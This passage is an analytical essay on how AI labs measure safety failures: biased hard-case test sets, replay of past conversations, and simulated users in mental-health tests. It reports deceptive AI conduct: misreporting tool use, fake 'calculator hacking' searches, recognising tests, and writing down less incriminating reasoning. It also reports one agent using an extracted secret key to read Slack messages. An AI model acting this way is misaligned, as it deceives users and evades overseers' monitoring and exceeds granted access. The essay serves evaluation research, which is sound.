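Rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair if the test set was built from prompts that model consistently fails. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 10,000 prompts. Each consistently fails on 100 of them, and 30 of those prompts are the same for both models. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first model fails on all 100 prompts and the second on only 30, so the second appears to have 70% fewer failures. A test set made from the second model's failures would favor the first by the same amount.

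The same bias can exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose the second model failed on 80 of the 10,000 prompts, and the first model had also failed on 24 of those. The true reduction would be 20%, but the test set would show 76% because it would not include the prompts that caused the other 56 failures.

A company can avoid this by screening the same prompts with both models and keeping every prompt on which either one fails. In the example with two equally good models, this gives 170 prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them.

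The size of the bias depends on how many failures the two models share. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that successive OpenAI models differ considerably in which questions they get wrong. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each, and looked for questions where the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points. On a test of following precise instructions, the average score fell by 2.0 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer model did reliably better on 10.7% of the prompts and reliably worse on 13.3%. A test set built from GPT-5.4's failures would tend to include the prompts that improved and leave out many of those that got worse, so it could show improvement even though overall performance had declined slightly.

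These questions tested knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, not safety. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models' answers were often inconsistent, so changes may be less common elsewhere.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured the bias against models used to select the test items. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and models had to judge whether each was grammatical. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models from different companies misjudged it. For each company, the researchers then rescored the models on the sentences that qualified without counting that company's model. Chance was 0 on the scoring scale, and the best model scored 0.36. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed.

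The bias also lowered the scores of two later xAI models that weren't used to choose the sentences, presumably because they still had some of their predecessor's weaknesses. The bias may therefore be smaller in comparisons between successive versions of one company's model than in comparisons between unrelated models, because the new version fails on many of the same prompts.

An earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found a similar penalty in much smaller models. The researchers took four collections of language questions and removed the ones that were easy for a chosen model, using 18 different models in turn. On one collection, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models varied with the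 choice of filtering model, and models did especially badly on sets filtered with a version of themselves.

The filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. This is a particular concern for mental health, because clinicians already disagree about many ordinary replies. A set of hard cases might contain even more replies whose grades depend on which clinician grades them.

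*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice legal questions, guarded against the bias by screening the questions with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and reporting results only for other models. A company comparing two versions of its assistant could similarly use prompts on which a third model failed. But the comparison would still favour the new version if the third model resembled the old version more than the new one.

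OpenAI acknowledges the problem for one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which uses a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected", because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. That shows whether Astra's training works on unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair. A second test is fairer because its attackers adapt to each model's answers and so look for that model's own weaknesses. Astra improved on that test too.

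This bias could explain the October 2025 results, but so could successful training. On eleven older test sets, the change in failures between the August and October models ranged from a 12% rise, for extremism, to a 58% fall, for sexual exploitation. On the two new sets, built around existing models' weak spots, failures fell by 90 to 95%. OpenAI had also concentrated its training on those two areas. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI could have also collected the October model's failures and run the August model on them.

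### Test sets compared with live traffic

Williams and colleagues compare test-set and production results for nine categories in each of three successive releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. The table shows six of them. The production counts are again approximate because they come from rounded sample sizes.

| Category and models | Test-set failures | Bad replies in production, per 100,000 | Approximate production counts | 95% interval for the production change |
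|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% to 1.3% (−72%) | 5.0 to 3.7 (−26%) | 10 and 26 | −64% to +53% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 8.7% to 0.9% (−90%) | 9.4 to 7.2 (−23%) | 19 and 14 | −61% to +52% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% (−100%) | 13.2 to 11.4 (−14%) | 26 and 80 | −44% to +34% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% (−87%) | 38.0 to 17.8 (−53%) | 76 and 36 | −69% to −30% |
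| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% (+128%) | 35.2 to 19.7 (−44%) | 70 and 39 | −62% to −17% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% (−41%) | 53.0 to 88.7 (+67%) | 106 and 177 | +32% to +113% |

In the first three rows, the production rate may not have changed, and the intervals exclude falls as large as those on the test sets. For self-harm, for example, bad replies in production could have fallen by up to 64%, but probably not by the 72% measured on the test set. OpenAI described the test-set improvements on self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing as statistically significant. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores on those prompts, but statistical significance doesn't measure how much users' experience improved.

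For violent wrongdoing and sexual content, the test set and production moved in opposite directions, and the production changes are too large to be due to chance. About 12 of the 27 production changes meet this standard, while chance alone would produce one or two. The test set moved in the same direction as production in seven of those 12. Twelve comparisons are too few to tell whether the test sets are a moderately good guide to production or no guide at all.

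Some of these disagreements may be due to changes in what users asked for, since a rise in requests for sexual content could have outweighed better replies to each request.

The mix of failures on a test set can also differ from the mix in production. Suppose 90% of the failures on a self-harm test set are replies to people who ask outright for methods, but such replies make up only 20% of the failures in production, where most failures are replies that miss a hint. An update that fixes only the replies to explicit requests would cut test-set failures by 90% but production failures by only 20%, so the test-set result would overstate the improvement for users.

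Training on similar examples could widen the gap. For two tests of whether outsiders can hijack the model with hidden instructions, OpenAI says that the test examples come from the same data as the training examples, so they don't show how the model handles new attacks. OpenAI doesn't say this about the Production Benchmarks. But a company that collects its model's failures has an obvious reason to train on similar conversations, and the test score could then improve more than the model's replies in other kinds of conversation.

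### Scores from different system cards

A test set can keep its name while its contents and grading change. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), failures on sexual content involving minors fall from 8.4% for GPT-5.1 to 5.2% for GPT-5.2, a 38% reduction. The earlier figures for the same two models showed a 90% reduction. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and data change and it may retest a more recent version of an old model.

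In the same card, GPT-5.4 fails on 1.3% of the self-harm set, GPT-5.5 on 8.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 5.5%. The 72% reduction did not persist in the next model's results. The newer models may handle these conversations worse, or the set may now include more of their own failures. OpenAI doesn't report which models the prompts came from.

Some of the sets also appear to be small. All seven scores for gore are multiples of 1/65, and all the scores for extremism are multiples of 1/53, which suggests sets of 65 and 53 conversations. A perfect score on 53 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.5% on prompts of that kind. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had perfect scores on extremism, yet the rate of bad replies in that category in production rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. The earlier rate is based on only about two bad replies, but chance would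 not easily explain the rise.

### The case for hard cases

Hard-case test sets can include dangerous conversations that a traffic sample would miss. Williams and colleagues argue for using ordinary traffic, but they say stress tests remain crucial for this reason. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. A company that knows of 50 conversations that can cause such a failure can test every new model on all of them before release. For failures that serious, knowing whether the model can still make them may matter more than knowing how often it does.

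Both models also answer the same prompts, so holidays, news stories and new users can't affect the comparison. A fall in self-harm failures from 4.7% to 1.3% is useful evidence of improvement on those conversations, even if it is a poor estimate of the change in production.

When a test set consists of older models' failures, the bias favours the newer model, so a worse score for that model can be more informative than a better one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, treats the gore results as a "canary" because, although gore itself doesn't worry him much, a model that can't control it may have other problems. Failures on that set rose from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42% for Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models. If the set has 65 conversations, the rise for Sol is from 13 failures to 19, which could easily be chance, but Luna's 27 failures probably reflect a real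 difference.

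## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Before releasing a new model, a company can replay ordinary past conversations by giving the model their openings. Two models can then be compared on the same prompts, which isn't possible in live traffic, where each model gets different conversations. A hard-case test set also gives both models the same prompts, but those prompts are unusual. OpenAI calls the replay method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4).

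### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from the current model's traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
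4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for the new model's rate in live traffic.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Fixing the instructions in advance means that nobody can adjust the grader later to make a forecast look better.

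The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. For the nine, it also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

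| Failure | GPT-5.2, live traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it missed the large rise in emotional reliance. In all three mental-health areas, GPT-5.2's old rate was closer than the forecast to the actual outcome. For self-harm and mental health, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

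The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied an 85% drop from GPT-5.2's rate in live traffic, but the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues emphasise how often replay correctly predicted the direction of change. In 13 of the 27 comparisons between test sets and live traffic described earlier, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and OpenAI's hard-case test sets in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the test sets in 16.

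Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the test set. The researchers counted these ties as wrong answers for the test set. One of the three, a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, is based on only about four bad replies from the first model and two from the second. Without extremism, replay predicted the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the test sets in 7 of 10. The two cases where they differ both concern violent wrongdoing, so this is weak evidence that replay predicts direction better.

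A forecast can also predict the direction of a change correctly but be far off on its size. In replays of the same conversations, the rate of bad self-harm replies fell 82%, from 7.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 1.3 for GPT-5.2. In live traffic, it fell 9%, from 5.5 to 5.0. If the researchers replayed about 200,000 conversations with each model, the 82% is based on roughly 14 bad replies from GPT-5.1 and 2 from GPT-5.2, so chance could explain much of the difference between the replay and live results.

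Across all 60 forecasts (20 kinds of failure for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Any forecast that reflects which failures are common will have a high correlation, because some are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

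### The test against no change

The researchers' main hypothesis was that replay would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* live replies fail, the score is

*−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N*

and lower is better. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers then calculated how often an average at least as favourable to replay would arise if each difference were equally likely to favour either method. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain.

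Common failures dominate this average, so it provides little information about rare ones. The poor forecast for fabricated facts affected the total about 700 times as much as the one for self-harm. Replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out, but its average would have been much worse if lying about tools had been left out instead.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes are the ones a company most needs to foresee. But assuming no change is bound to do badly on rates chosen because they changed, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be.

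### Preregistration and later corrections

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by filing their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules in a public registry before seeing the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

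After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the estimates from the hard-case test sets, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made both comparisons less favourable to replay. The table shows how often replay had the better score at each stage, with the p-value for the average.

| Version | Against no change | Against hard-case estimates |
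|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

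The hard-case estimates were also a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers converted test scores into live rates by fitting a line through data from only three earlier models for each kind of failure. GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score on non-violent wrongdoing, so the estimate was 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misbehaviour above the threshold discussed earlier, and the audit of live traffic found none. The audit would have caught calculator hacking, an earlier failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release.

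### An imperfect copy of the product

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. If *r*(A→B) is the failure rate when model A answers openings from model B's traffic, then

*forecast / actual rate = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / actual rate ]*

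The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures the effect of the replay setting, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel. If older conversations double the measured rate and the replay setting halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay setting. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the replay and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search can give different results a month later. Removing personal details can also cause errors. OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this step was making its grader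 flag fabricated facts where there were none.

Changes in what people asked mattered less in this study, but it covered only a few months and a series of similar models. A new feature or a major news event could cause much larger changes. Rates also drift while a single model is in use, so the researchers think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

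A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

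| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84 to 76% |

The separate copy labeled real and replayed conversations as tests about equally often, so its answers didn't help tell them apart. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often doing homework or trying out the model's abilities. One commenter on a forum post about the work by Williams and colleagues noted that tool errors and unexpected file changes can also make a model suspicious, and suggested this as a reason the rate is lower in replay.

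The traditional tests were coding tasks, mathematics and artificial scenarios about deception or cheating, whose format makes them easy to recognize as tests. They didn't include the hard-case sets that OpenAI builds from real conversations. OpenAI says tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem, so the 99% figure shouldn't count against its mental-health test sets.

### Comparing two models on the same conversations

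To measure a reduction, a company can replay the same openings with both the old model and the new one. Any error that multiplies both rates equally then cancels out of their ratio. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses this approach on conversations from GPT-5.5's traffic. It forecasts that the rate of bad replies on mental health would fall about 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many kinds of failure. With around ten kinds tested, about one significant change could be due to chance. The card reports only two significant changes in disallowed content, one of which was a 40% rise in sexual content.

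A rate of 0.02% is 20 per 100,000, nearly four times GPT-5.4's live rate of 5.2 per 100,000. OpenAI had changed its replay method in the meantime, so the difference doesn't show that the newer models are worse. The same changes prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It did check the replay setting by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check is useful but doesn't test whether forecasts for a new model are accurate.

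The card also reports that the replay found no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the method underestimated how often this behaviour occurred by a factor of 21, so this result is not very reassuring until live traffic confirms it.

### Coding agents and GPT-6 Astra

Replay is harder for an agent, which may read files, run commands and change databases hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

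To test the realism, a judge (GPT-5.4) was shown a real continuation and a replayed one and asked which was real. The judge picked the replayed one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the extra help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, according to Astra's system card. A monitor graded each model's final turn for misaligned actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

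| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Flags fell from 73 to 34, a reduction of 53%. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 69%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it had fewer flags of most other kinds.

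OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the result as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but does not give the underlying rates. OpenAI's system card treats the result mainly as a sign of the risk within the company, because OpenAI's staff use the agent differently from its customers. Part of Astra's improvement over Sol may only reverse an earlier increase, since a previous OpenAI replay found that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, which is some evidence that replay works for coding agents.

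Astra's greater awareness of being tested is a more serious problem. In the original tasks, which several models had carried out, the rate of such awareness was only 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This helps, but it can't exclude cases where Astra suspected a test without saying so. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, picked Astra's replayed work as real 42.6% of the time. But Astra may notice signs of a test that Sol misses.

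The monitor also depends on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 70% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 40% rather than 53%. Missed cases would explain the whole reduction only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are visible without the reasoning, but more plausible for deception. OpenAI reports that an earlier version of the monitor caught 97.6% of severe cases in repeated tests on 21 real transcripts, but those transcripts predate Astra.

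### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The failure rates they forecast from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

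*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agents, because WildChat contains little tool use. Withholding the models' private reasoning from the grader, as most outsiders would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

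Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. They caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and that both methods may mostly measure general quality.

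An outsider could use WildChat to check a claimed reduction, but only with a very large sample. At GPT-5's live rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about six bad self-harm replies, and about two after a 65% reduction. Replaying all 1 million with both models would give about 56 and 20 bad replies, enough to estimate the reduction at between roughly 41 and 79%. These figures assume that WildChat users bring up self-harm as often as ChatGPT users do, which is doubtful because WildChat users knew their chats would become public. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled also had only one or two user messages, so they are of little use for studying crises that develop over many hours.

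### One reply at a time

Replay tests only the new model's next reply, in a conversation where the old model wrote all the earlier ones. This can make the measured failure rate too high. If the old model has agreed with a user's delusion 39 times, replay tests how the new model writes the fortieth reply, but the new model might have challenged the delusion at the start, and the conversation would never have reached that point. The measured rate can also be too low if the new model encourages emotional reliance gradually, through replies that each seem too minor for the grader to fail.

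Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That finding may hold for most of the 20 kinds of failure, since many happen within a single reply. It is less convincing for delusions and emotional reliance, where the assistant's replies can change what the user writes next. Replay can't capture that effect because the real user never saw the new model's reply.

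## Conversations with simulated users compared with real ones

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, such as someone with mania who has stopped sleeping. Unlike the person in a replayed conversation, it can react to what a new model writes. Testers can run the conversation for many turns to see whether the assistant gradually goes along with a delusion, without putting anyone in danger. But the failure rate they measure matches the rate among real users only if the simulated users behave as real people would and each kind of user appears as often as it does among real users.

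### From a persona to a score

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test from Spring Health, is a typical example. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works.

1. The designers write personas, which are short descriptions of the people to be played. VERA-MH has 100, each with an age, a level of suicide risk, a history of suicidal thoughts, a degree of social isolation and a tendency to be open or guarded. Clinicians decided that 30% should be at high risk, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk.
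2. A language model plays each persona in a conversation with the assistant. Neither side follows a script, so every run is different. The designers recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each.
3. Another language model grades the whole conversation against a rubric, a written set of standards. In VERA-MH, it works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and asks about the most serious failures first.
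4. The testers add up the grades. VERA-MH sets aside conversations in which the grader found no suicide risk, and reports what share of the rest got each rating.

Language models don't write like people in crisis by default. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the assistant profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to shorten the messages and let the users leave once the assistant stopped being helpful, and many now leave, apparently out of frustration.

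The personas also differ from a real population in how their traits combine. Within each risk level, the designers assigned the other traits independently and at random, so social isolation is about as common among the low-risk personas as among the high-risk ones. This is unlikely to be true of real people.

### The mix of personas

The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

*overall failure rate = sum over groups of (group's share of personas × failure rate within the group)*

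The designers choose the shares. The following table uses invented failure rates for an old and a new model.

| Persona's suicide risk | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 4% |
| Medium | 20% | 8% |
| Low | 10% | 10% |

The update has almost eliminated failures with people who are obviously in danger but has not reduced them with people who only hint at danger. The overall improvement depends on how many of each the designers included in the test.

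| Mix of personas (high, medium, low) | Old model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 81% |
| One third each | 23.3% | 7.3% | 69% |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 13.0% | 9.4% | 28% |

The middle row uses VERA-MH's own mix of personas, excluding those with no risk. The last row is probably closest to real traffic, where mild or ambiguous signs of risk should be much more common than explicit plans. A company could truthfully report any of the three reductions.

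Someone who knew how common each group was among real users could correct the overall rate by putting those shares into the formula. The correction assumes that the assistant fails as often with a simulated low-risk person as with a real one. It also can't account for people none of the personas represent, because the sum doesn't include their failure rate.

### How simulated people behave

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tests the assumption about behaviour by having both simulated and human users work with AI agents on the same kinds of task. With simulated users, agents chose the right action but got its details wrong in 32.2% of cases. With humans, the figure ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% depending on the group, and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated figure is near the middle of the human range, so an evaluator who looked only at averages might consider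 the simulation accurate and miss the group for whom the agents worked worst.

Agents left out required information or included wrong information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2 to 23.6% with humans. Users were the main source of 62.2% of failures in the human conversations, whereas agents caused nearly half of the failures in the simulated ones. The researchers suggest that simulated users follow instructions more precisely and adapt more readily, so the agent makes more of the remaining mistakes.

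The same tendency could matter in a mental-health crisis, although none of these tasks involved one. A simulated user told to hint at suicide may do so clearly and at the expected point, while a real person may mention it once, in the middle of a question about rent, and then change the subject.

Sheahan and Carroll compared 11 models and found that replayed public conversations and Petri's invented scenarios ranked them in almost the same order. If that holds more widely, a simulated test can show which of two models is better even when it can't show how often either fails.

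An assistant may also recognise that a simulated user is a test. GPT-5.2 could recognise the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues tried, though role-played patients may be harder to spot. If a new model recognises the simulation more often than the old one, some of the apparent improvement may disappear with real users.

### SIM-VAIL

VERA-MH looks only at suicide risk. SIM-VAIL, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, covers a wider range of problems, and its simulated users put more pressure on the assistant. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* contains the instructions for 30 simulated users, which combine five conditions with six intentions. The conditions are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, a persistent fear of rejection or abandonment. Each simulated user wants the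 assistant to do one of the following:

- confirm a distorted belief
- become their main source of support
- treat their symptoms as something admirable
- approve of their avoiding treatment, other people or uncertainty
- support a risky decision
- agree that nothing is wrong

The simulated users must steer towards this goal without stating it. One, for example, has friends who worry that the user may be manic, and invites the assistant to agree that the friends are overreacting. The instructions forbid asking for methods of self-harm or violence. A language model then grades the assistant from 1 to 10 on each of 13 scales, including sycophancy, encouragement of dependence, and stigma.

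*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports on 810 conversations and concludes that chatbots often amplify the simulated users' vulnerabilities, according to a summary of the paper. A therapist who writes as epachesky describes the results of an earlier preprint in more detail in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*. The researchers found worrying behaviour in most of the nine chatbots they tested and with almost every kind of user, though less of it in newer models. The behaviour was worst with mania, psychosis and depression, especially when the user wanted their symptoms admired. Grok 4 did worst overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best.

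Each of the nine chatbots had 90 of the 810 conversations, three with each of the 30 simulated users. This is enough to reveal large differences between chatbots, but not to determine which one is best for, for example, a person with OCD who wants reassurance.

The researchers also found that some changes that made a chatbot less likely to help with harmful actions made it more likely to encourage emotional dependence. A company that measured only help with harmful actions would see an improvement, even though its users might be no better off.

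The preprint relied on an automated grader that, as far as epachesky could tell, no clinicians had checked. The published article adds a validation study, in which clinicians annotated conversations using a written instruction sheet. This is an important check on the grader, but a grader can be accurate about conversations that rarely happen. SIM-VAIL's simulated users are all vulnerable and all push for a bad reply. Anthropic's figures from live traffic suggest that this matters a great deal, since Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. SIM-VAIL is good evidence that these failures are possible and that they take different forms with different conditions, but it doesn't estimate how many real users encounter them.

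The simulated conversations are also short. Those in SIM-VAIL last ten turns, and epachesky points out that people who rely on a chatbot for support may use it for hours a day.

### Transluce's evaluation

On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test. It used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania to test 77 model variants that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. The test produced more than 50,000 conversations, with more than a million messages in total. Automated graders checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

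The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they helped users reach human support more often.

The remaining failures tend to occur when the assistant treats a crisis as a practical task. Newer models will still help write fiction about suicide when the details suggest that the user is writing about themselves, and some will help with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, as when an assistant urges the user to seek support and then supplies the farewell note. A grader that checks for a crisis hotline would pass that reply and one that checks for harmful help would fail it, so two companies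 using these graders could report very different trends for the same model.

#### Apps and APIs

Most outside testers use models through an API, the interface for software developers, while most people use an app such as ChatGPT. A model can behave differently in an app because the app adds its own system prompt and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare models' behavior in the apps and through the API. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that direct users to help.

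This finding makes API tests more credible as a guide to what current users experience. It also suggests that the main benefit of the apps' extra safeguards is the banner, which tests like VERA-MH miss because they grade only the text of the reply. GPT-4o and other models of its generation were no longer available in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. It is therefore unknown whether the apps made those models safer. If they did, the rates of 69 to 82% overstate how often real users had their delusions reinforced, and the improvement since then is smaller than it looks.

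#### Checks against real use

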